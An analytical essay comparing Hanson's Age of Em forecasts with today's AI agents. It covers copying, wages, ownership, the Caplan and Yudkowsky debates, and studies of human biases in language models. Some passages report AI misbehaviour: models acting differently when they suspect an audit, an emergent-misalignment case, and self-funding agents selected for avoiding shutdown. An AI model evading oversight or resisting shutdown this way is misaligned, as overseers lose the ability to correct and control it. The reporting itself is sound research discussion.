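Each of Hanson's predictions depends on cheap copying, competition, or human psychology, and many depend on more than one. For example, Hanson found studies showing that the most productive workers are more often married and religious, so an employer who copies these workers also gets those habits. Competition leads employers to choose the most productive people, but the wish to marry comes with their skills only because the copies are of human brains.

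| Prediction | What it rests on | Nearest thing among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Employers train one worker and copy it many times | Copying alone | Every instance has the trained weights |
| Stored copies can restart later | Copying alone | Saved weights and session records |
| Firms with better workers soon displace weaker ones | Copying and competition | Customers switch to better models |
| Pay falls towards hardware cost | Copying and competition | Falling prices, with markups |
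| A 12-hour working day | Competition and the human need for rest | None |
| Most workers are married and religious | Competition and human psychology | None |
| Workers peak at 50 or older, then grow inflexible and retire | Human ageing | None, though better models replace old ones |
| Faster workers have higher status | Human psychology | None |

Some predictions that seem to be about copying also depend on human needs. Spurs save money largely because they need no hardware for sleep, but agents never sleep, so this saving doesn't apply to them.

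### Whole workers and single tasks

An em lawyer can do everything that the human she was copied from could, including the parts of the job that nobody has written down. In Overcoming Bias' *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that imperfect emulations will come first but thinks they will be far less useful in most jobs. He compares them to people on recreational drugs, who emulate normal people very well but still make poor employees.

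Language models went on sale with much larger gaps in their abilities, because customers can use them only for the tasks they do well. Claude Fable 5 failed on more than four-fifths of the Remote Labor Index's projects, but its success rate was still nearly twice that of the next-best model, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Suppose a company has five lawyers, who each spend 24 hours a week reviewing contracts and 16 negotiating and talking to clients. Ems of a better lawyer could take all five jobs. If AI agents can do only the reviewing, 80 hours of work a week remain, enough for two lawyers. If cheaper reviews then bring in two and a half times as many contracts, the company needs all five again.

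So far, agents seem to compete mainly with junior staff. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Tsyvinski, 2026) compared 34.8 million American job postings with records of AI use on OpenRouter. The study counts a firm as more exposed to agents if its share price moves more closely with weekly agent use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed had 2.11% lower growth in job postings over the next six months. The effect was concentrated in non-senior jobs and was not statistically significant for senior ones. Share prices reflect investors' expectations as well as what firms do with agents, so the measure is indirect. However, exposure measured before the release of Claude Code 2.0, a more capable coding agent, also predicted weaker hiring afterwards.

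Hanson expects the first people scanned to be at the peak of their careers, so the earliest em lawyers would compete with senior partners rather than junior associates.

### Retraining a mind

An employer can choose which ems to use but can do little to change them. Hanson thinks tweaks might weaken an em's interest in art, sex or parenting, or enlarge a brain region, but would probably not remove any major human capacity. So an em who only reviews contracts would still need hardware to run most of the abilities she never uses at work.

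A developer can train a small model for contract review that lacks many of a larger model's abilities, and can retrain a model that does the job badly. Hadfield and Koh point out that most people dislike work, so firms have to supervise and motivate them, while a developer could in principle design an agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. Hanson expected em firms to be larger and better managed than today's firms. Firms staffed by agents might grow larger still if the need for supervision no longer limited their size.

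Retraining is easier than brain surgery, but it can have strange side effects. Hadfield and Koh describe an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code also suggested that a user having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin. Traits can be linked in a model, as they are in a person, but developers have no long record of models doing ordinary work from which to learn which traits go together.

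### Who owns the worker's earnings?

Ems with the same rights as Hanson's contract lawyer could save and invest what they earned. Hanson expects them to invest better than humans and to spend less of their investment income, so the human share of wealth would fall even though total human wealth grew rapidly.

For example, suppose ems start with 1% of all wealth and double it every month, while humans double theirs every two months. After 14 months, humans are 128 times as rich as before, but their share has fallen from 99% to 44%.

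If ems are property, humans will keep all the wealth however badly they invest it, Caplan argued in *Hanson's Predictions* on his blog, Bet On It: "Humans own ems, ems own nothing." AI agents today are property. Their owners collect the income and decide whether to pay for more instances, so an agent cannot multiply by saving its wages. Humans as a group keep everything, but most of it could go to the few who own the models and the chips.

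Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to fit agents into the law. Governments could require each agent to have a registered person or company that is legally responsible for what it does. Or they could treat an agent like a corporation, which can sue and be sued in its own name. The agent would then need assets a court could seize, because otherwise someone it harmed might win damages and collect nothing. Either system would need ways to identify and register agents, and these do not yet exist.

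### Caplan's robot-like humans

Caplan doubts that ems would differ much from other AI. In his Econlib review of the book, he asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble, uncomplaining workaholics with little personal life. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, ordinary people's behavior is a poor guide to how ems will behave. In a shorter assessment, also on Econlib, he called talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly".

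He also expects ems to be slaves. In another Econlib post (2016), he argued that, apart from morals and law, the only selfish reason not to use slaves is that owners don't know how much each worker can do. An em's owner could find out by making a few dozen copies and threatening them with death, and could then punish any other copy that did less. He added in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test* that docile ems would be even more profitable, because their owners would not need to spend money frightening them.

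In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by comparing them with ourselves. He argues that ems could be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than people today without becoming robots. He adds that threats of pain seem to motivate only the most routine physical work.

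The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander expected employers to use drugs and mental tweaks until ems thought about nothing except their current task. In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson objects that such ems would do worse work. He argues that breaks make people more productive, that letting their minds wander helps them notice hidden problems, and that people who attend to office politics often get ahead of those who attend only to their tasks.

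On slavery, Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* adds that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned must therefore either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will.

Caplan and Hanson also tried to measure their disagreement. Caplan had said that at least 90% of the book's details were wrong if ems were robot-like slaves, so Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan drew the pages from half of the book's sections and lowered his estimate to 80%. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 19 claims that Caplan had clearly judged. Caplan disputed 12 of them, six of those only because he thought ems would be robot-like.

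Caplan accepted that firms with productive em teams could copy those teams and quickly displace weaker firms, and that few humans could earn wages competing with ems. He rejected claims about clans, personal identity and the excuses ems would make to avoid social pressure. The claims he accepted rest mostly on copying and competition, and many of those he rejected rest on psychology, though five pages are a small sample.

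Hanson has the better evidence about ems, because he could cite many studies of productive workers, while Caplan pointed to the economics of slavery. But Hanson's argument depends on useful and useless habits being hard to separate in a human brain. A developer who wants an AI agent that needs no breaks does not have to find a person like that, get anyone's consent to a scan, or damage anyone's brain. Caplan's description therefore fits AI agents much better than it fits ems.

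Caplan thinks docile ems would be good for humans. He calculates that if ems had ordinary human motives, and each generation had even a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure within a single human year would be about 40%, because fast ems would live through so many generations in that time.

### Human habits in language models

AI agents are somewhat like people because their models learn from human writing. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* reports that GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects across dozens of psychology experiments, though it often exaggerated them.

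Newer models look less human in some of these tests. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave six models information about real people and asked them to answer as those people would. The models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 biases the people had shown. One scenario tests whether people would rather risk harm by doing nothing than by acting. About 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine in it, compared with 0.2% to 9.4% for the five models with reported figures. People tend to continue a failing project because they have already spent money on it, but five of the six models did the opposite.

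*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers about preferences, such as whether to gamble to avoid a loss, but more rational, and so less human-like, answers about probabilities. Claude 3 Opus answered four of six preference questions as most people do, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten questions about beliefs correctly. Those models date from 2024, however, and none of the newer DeepSeek models that Zhang and Ma tested took more risks when a choice was described in terms of losses.

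A model may also imitate a human bias only because it recognises the experiment. In Solomon Asch's test of conformity, actors give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and about a third of real participants go along with them. Bose (2026) repeated the test in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* with three open-weight models and scripted companions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the instructions described an ordinary group task, but it conformed 83.3% of the time when they named the Asch experiment, sometimes stating the right answer before giving the wrong one. The two Llama models almost never conformed under either set of instructions. But when Bose named the experiment and also told the larger one that it was warm and cooperative and valued group harmony, it conformed 46.2% of the time.

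Hanson also expected ems in unusual situations to suspect that they were in a simulation, and to behave especially loyally in case somebody was testing them. Models respond to signs of a test too, but less reliably. Bose cites research in which models refused more requests when they suspected an audit, and carried out harmful tasks up to twice as often when a scenario seemed unreal.

An experiment on overwork is closer to Hanson's subject. In Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, the economists Andrew Hall, Alex Imas and Jeremy Nguyen ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro summarised documents. They made some agents revise adequate work five or six times without explanation, and also varied the agents' pay, how polite the manager was, and whether agents risked being replaced for poor work. Each agent then completed a survey of its political attitudes.

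Repeated revision made the agents more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, by about 2% to 5% of the survey's scale. In a smaller follow-up, agents passed this attitude to later instances through their notes. Pay and treatment made no big difference, although someone relying on the history of human labour relations would have expected unfair pay and rude managers to matter too. The economists accept that the agents may have been playing a role, and they measured what the agents said but did not test whether their work got worse.

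These studies justify using human psychology to decide what to test in a model, but not to predict the result. An em would have the same biases as the person it was copied from, because it emulates that person's brain. A model may show a human bias, lack it or show the reverse, and a single sentence in its instructions can change which of these happens. The predictions in Hanson's chapters on marriage and religion depend on workers resembling humans much more closely than these models do.

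### An agent that pays for its own computing

Some of Hanson's predictions failed for AI agents only because agents are property. They could return if an agent held money and spent it on its own operation. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, say that such an agent can fund itself when:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud computing + transaction fees + failed attempts

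The Remote Labor Index suggests that agents may be getting close. If clients paid Claude Fable 5.2 what they paid freelancers, but only for acceptable work, it would earn an average of $261 per attempt, assuming it did equally well on cheap and expensive projects. That is more than the $150 Fable 5 was allowed to spend.

But an agent that can do a job must also find customers. In one anecdotal case, an agent that published its finances on the blog samiopenlife spent $2,370 in 79 days and earned $50. One platform suspended its account without giving a reason, and all of the agent's bids on a marketplace for agents failed.

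Suppose an agent earns $30 a day from customers, spends $20, and needs $100 to set up a copy. If the agent and all its copies put their surplus into making more copies, their number doubles every ten days and reaches 64 after 60 days. If each pays half of its surplus to the developer, there are only eight after 60 days. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers will want a return. But agents that keep their whole surplus would multiply faster.

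Growth would stop once competition among copies cut each one's earnings to $20 a day. This is Hanson's Malthusian wage, without the minimum that an em might insist on. Lenders could also return, advancing the $100 for a share of the copy's earnings. Competition would favour agents that were good at earning money and avoiding shutdown, whether or not their developer wanted those traits. In this example, people could stop the growth by shutting down about 7% of the agents each day, because too few would then survive the ten days needed to pay for a copy.

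Such an agent would be less independent than an em if it used a closed model, because the developer would charge a markup on every token and could cut the agent off. Only an agent based on an open-weight model could run its own weights on a computer it bought.

Owning property might also give agents a reason to respect other people's property, as Hanson hoped it would for ems. But Qu and colleagues expect agents to keep their money in cryptographic wallets, where whoever holds the key controls the money. An agent that could protect its savings without courts would have less reason than an em to care whether courts protected other people's property.

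## How did the forecasts fare once language models came first?

Hanson's work on brain emulations, or ems, makes two forecasts. The first is that ems would arrive before any other kind of AI could do most human work. The second describes the economy that would follow if they did. The first now looks wrong, since companies already sell the work of AI agents and nobody has faithfully emulated even a fly's brain. The second is harder to judge, because it applies only if ems come first and isn't disproved if they don't.

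### Why Hanson expected copied brains first

In 1994 Hanson reasoned that the brain is one of the most complex systems people know of, so designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest engineering problems. Computers would then reach the brain's raw power well before programmers knew how to make them think. Copying a brain would avoid the need to design a mind. His heading was conditional, "If A.I. Is Hard", but he added that the scenario seemed "rather likely".

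He expected other software to keep improving. Computers might beat people at many specific tasks, and people with computers might become many times more productive. But if removing the humans still reduced output substantially, human labour would stay valuable, and anyone who could run a brain on a computer could sell its labour.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson kept this order of events. He guessed from the past pace of AI research that other AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived, perhaps within a century. A 2016 review on the blog Bayesian Investor listed the idea that human-level intelligence is hard to understand among the book's most uncertain assumptions.

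### A route that needed neither scans nor design

Intelligence did turn out to be hard to understand. Developers build language models by training them on human text, not by scanning brains or writing down rules for thinking. The resulting models can draft a contract, but nobody could list the steps they follow.

Hanson was largely right that people would not know how to design a mind by hand, but he was wrong to treat copying a brain as the only alternative. A learning process could also produce a useful mind from human writing, without anyone designing it.

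Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain how such a model differs from an em. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causes. A language model trained on somebody's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but it would probably invent a memory if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions. An emulation would remember the event or say that it did not. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

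Most employers don't need that information. A company that wants its contracts checked needs a lawyer's skill, not her childhood memories, and text written by millions of people contains a great deal about contracts. Developers could therefore train useful AI workers on text long before anyone could emulate a person's brain.

### How far brain emulation has got

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its activity, and a computer model that fits both. Researchers have made progress on all three since the 2008 roadmap, but mostly in small animals:

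| Animal | Neurons | Progress by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Complete wiring map; models reproduce specific behaviours |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Several complete wiring maps; models reproduce known activity in some circuits |
| Mouse | about 70 million | No complete map; recordings cover about a million neurons in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | No complete map; simulations approach full scale, with greatly simplified biology |

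According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping fell from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion. Much of the cost comes from checking the computer's tracing of each cell. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that a mouse map would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for human proofreading. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' report, projects a cost of around $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to $86 billion.

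A wiring map doesn't show how each cell behaves, and recording that behaviour is further behind than mapping. No method has yet captured every electrical spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and at that pace recording capacity would take about 50 years to grow by the same factor. Progress could be faster if researchers learned to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

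According to the summary, animals with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests a few decades for humans. The 2008 roadmap gave roughly even odds by 2064, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). The European Union's Human Brain Project had about €1 billion over a decade from 2013, but several goals it took over from an earlier project proved harder than expected, according to a guide from the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025).

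Hanson's order of events, with ems arriving before human-level AI, could now happen only if other AI stalled for decades. Even then, ems would enter a labour market that already had cheap software workers. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that ems are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for mental work. An em has to run a whole human brain even to review a contract, so this seems right unless some jobs turn out to need the whole person.

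### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson had defended his view of AI progress in a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that began on Hanson's blog in 2008 and continued in person in 2011. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might improve its own design so fast that it left everyone else far behind within weeks or even hours, which he called "FOOM". Hanson also expected very fast growth, but thought it would come from many AIs, firms and owners trading improvements with one another.

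On which technology would come first, Hanson thought ems slightly more likely and Yudkowsky favoured AI. Yudkowsky was right, though both had stressed how uncertain they were. They also disagreed about how AI would work:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Favours Yudkowsky |
| What matters more, new algorithms or more computing? | Algorithms; a 2008 desktop might be able to run a human-level mind | Old methods on cheaper hardware, with a great deal of knowledge | Mostly favours Hanson |
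| Can different AI systems easily share improvements? | No | Yes, once designs become more alike | Mostly favours Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | A good enough design could do without most of it | Yes | Mixed |

People who have since scored the debate disagree about nearly every point except Cyc. On computing, Yudkowsky's defenders argue that with today's papers, researchers in 2008 could have got a long way on their own machines. They add that a trained model can run on a laptop, so the hard part is finding the right weights. Others reply that laptop models are much weaker than the best ones, and that finding the weights is what took so much computing.

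Most developers did settle on one basic design, the transformer, so many products share the benefit of an improvement to it. But merging two models' weights generally works only if they started from the same base model. On human knowledge, Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go better than any person without seeing a human game. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Language models are much less narrow, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

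Some of the disputes are about what Yudkowsky and Hanson actually predicted. Yudkowsky later counted GPT-3 in his favour because one fairly simple network had learned many subjects, and he remembered Hanson expecting each to need separate training. In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued that human-level AI would work across many fields, but it is hard to find a clear prediction that a simple design would be enough, so readers can credit either man.

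The main question, whether progress will be sudden and local, is still open. The leading developers have stayed within months of one another, and rivals learn from each other's models, as Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky expected the jump to begin when an AI became good enough to redesign itself, so several years of shared progress before that point are only weak evidence against his forecast.

### What Hanson has said since language models took off

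Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, at a time when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news. He was "pretty sure" that it would not come within 30 years and offered to bet on it. He still thought an emulation was a bit more likely than a language model to reach human level first.

His reason was partly personal. In 1983 impressive demonstrations persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he left graduate school to work on it. He came to believe that such demonstrations appear every decade and that people are bad at judging how much remains to be done. He preferred to look at what the economy pays for. Far more income went to human workers than to machines, and very little went to AI. He wrote that AI's share was rising very slowly and that the time to worry would be when it became high.

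By this measure, AI is still small but is now growing quickly. You and Bye's estimates put generative AI revenue at up to $200 billion a year in mid-2026. If the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, that is about a third of 1% of their earnings. But the leading developers' revenue has been growing about fivefold a year, and three more years at that rate would raise the share to about 40%. Growth will probably slow before then. Even so, Hanson's measure now supports a date of 2150 much less than it did when he wrote.

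Hanson has continued to consider both brain emulations and other kinds of AI. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a 2023 post in which he expects AI to dominate the economy in the next few centuries, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms". In his talk *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson (2023) suggested that the age of ems could begin in the next century. The outline of his interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast includes a segment on reaching full human-level AI in 60 to 90 years.

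Hanson also has a plan in case he is wrong about timing. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposes splitting a share in, say, a global stock fund into two parts. One pays out only if machines suddenly take most jobs before a set date, and the other only if they don't. If the whole share costs $100 and the first part sells for $5, the second should sell for $95. Workers would buy the first part and investors the second. The first part's price would also give a market estimate of the event's probability, though the estimate would be too high if buyers valued money more when they had no job.

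Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 wage against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, though, $300 buys a $30,000 payout, which replaces only one year's wages. A worker who never found another job would need much more, unless investments grew extremely fast after the event, as his theory of growth implies they might.

Hanson was still presenting the book in 2026, when he gave a talk under its title at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico. But the posts on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that autumn are mostly about morality and "cultural drift", his worry that modern cultures are changing in ways that make them less able to last (Hanson, 2026). In one post, he is "a bit more optimistic" about this problem if "broadly human-level AI, or ems" arrive before the present civilisation falls. Another post, *AI is Acceleration*, similarly refers to selection for "subsistence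 wage AIs (or ems)".

Hanson applies his arguments about wages, selection and growth to both brain emulations ("ems") and other AI. He expects growth to speed up enormously once factories can make workers of either kind. But he thinks the rest of such a world would depend greatly on which kind they were, and that a world of ems would keep much more of what people value.

### What a conditional forecast is worth

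Suppose p is the chance that ems come first, a is the chance of some outcome if they do, and b is its chance if another kind of AI does. The overall chance of the outcome is:

chance = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Hanson's prediction of pay near hardware cost has an 80% chance of coming true with ems and a 60% chance with other AI, while his prediction of a mostly married workforce has an 80% chance with ems and none with other AI. If p, the probability of the em scenario, falls from 50% to 2%, the chance of low pay drops only from 70% to about 60%, but the chance of a married workforce drops from 40% to under 2%. Hanson's conclusions remain relevant where they rest on premises that also hold for AI agents, such as cheap copying.

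The prices of AI agents' work are evidence about b but don't test a, so whether the forecast holds for AI agents doesn't show whether Hanson was right about ems. This makes a conditional forecast hard to prove wrong, because the forecaster can always answer that the condition was never met. Hanson took a greater risk by also predicting which technology would come first and offering to bet on dates.

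### A forecast made about language models

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, took a more direct approach in his August 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", written more than a year before ChatGPT. He started from the language models of the time, made his best guess about the next year, and then used that guess as the starting point for the year after. Collier (2026) went through the results with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

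He predicted that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer, in "bureaucracies" where one model calls on others and checks their work. This fairly describes agents and subagents. He expected AI assistants to become important in 2026, and they did. He also foresaw American restrictions on selling chips to China, though he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022.

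His wrong forecasts were mostly about society and chip production. He expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate systems for different political groups, which hasn't happened. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mainly used mathematics, programming and web research.

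A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contained 30 independent claims, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be 4%. Kokotajlo accepts this, and says writing out the details helps him notice when a scenario doesn't make sense. His record is impressive, but he helped grade it, and people are more likely to revisit old forecasts that are known to have done well.

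Kokotajlo's task was also easier in one respect, because he was forecasting five years ahead from a technology that already existed. In 1994 Hanson had no working example of an em or a general-purpose AI. He could use economic theory to work out how cheap copies would affect pay without knowing how anyone would build them, but he couldn't use it to predict which of the two would come first.

It could have corrected one of Kokotajlo's mistakes, though. He expected AI assistants to play video games with their users, because developers already knew how to train AI to play. He later realised that following a game requires a model to process a huge number of image tokens and would bring in little extra revenue. He told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math" about the business side.
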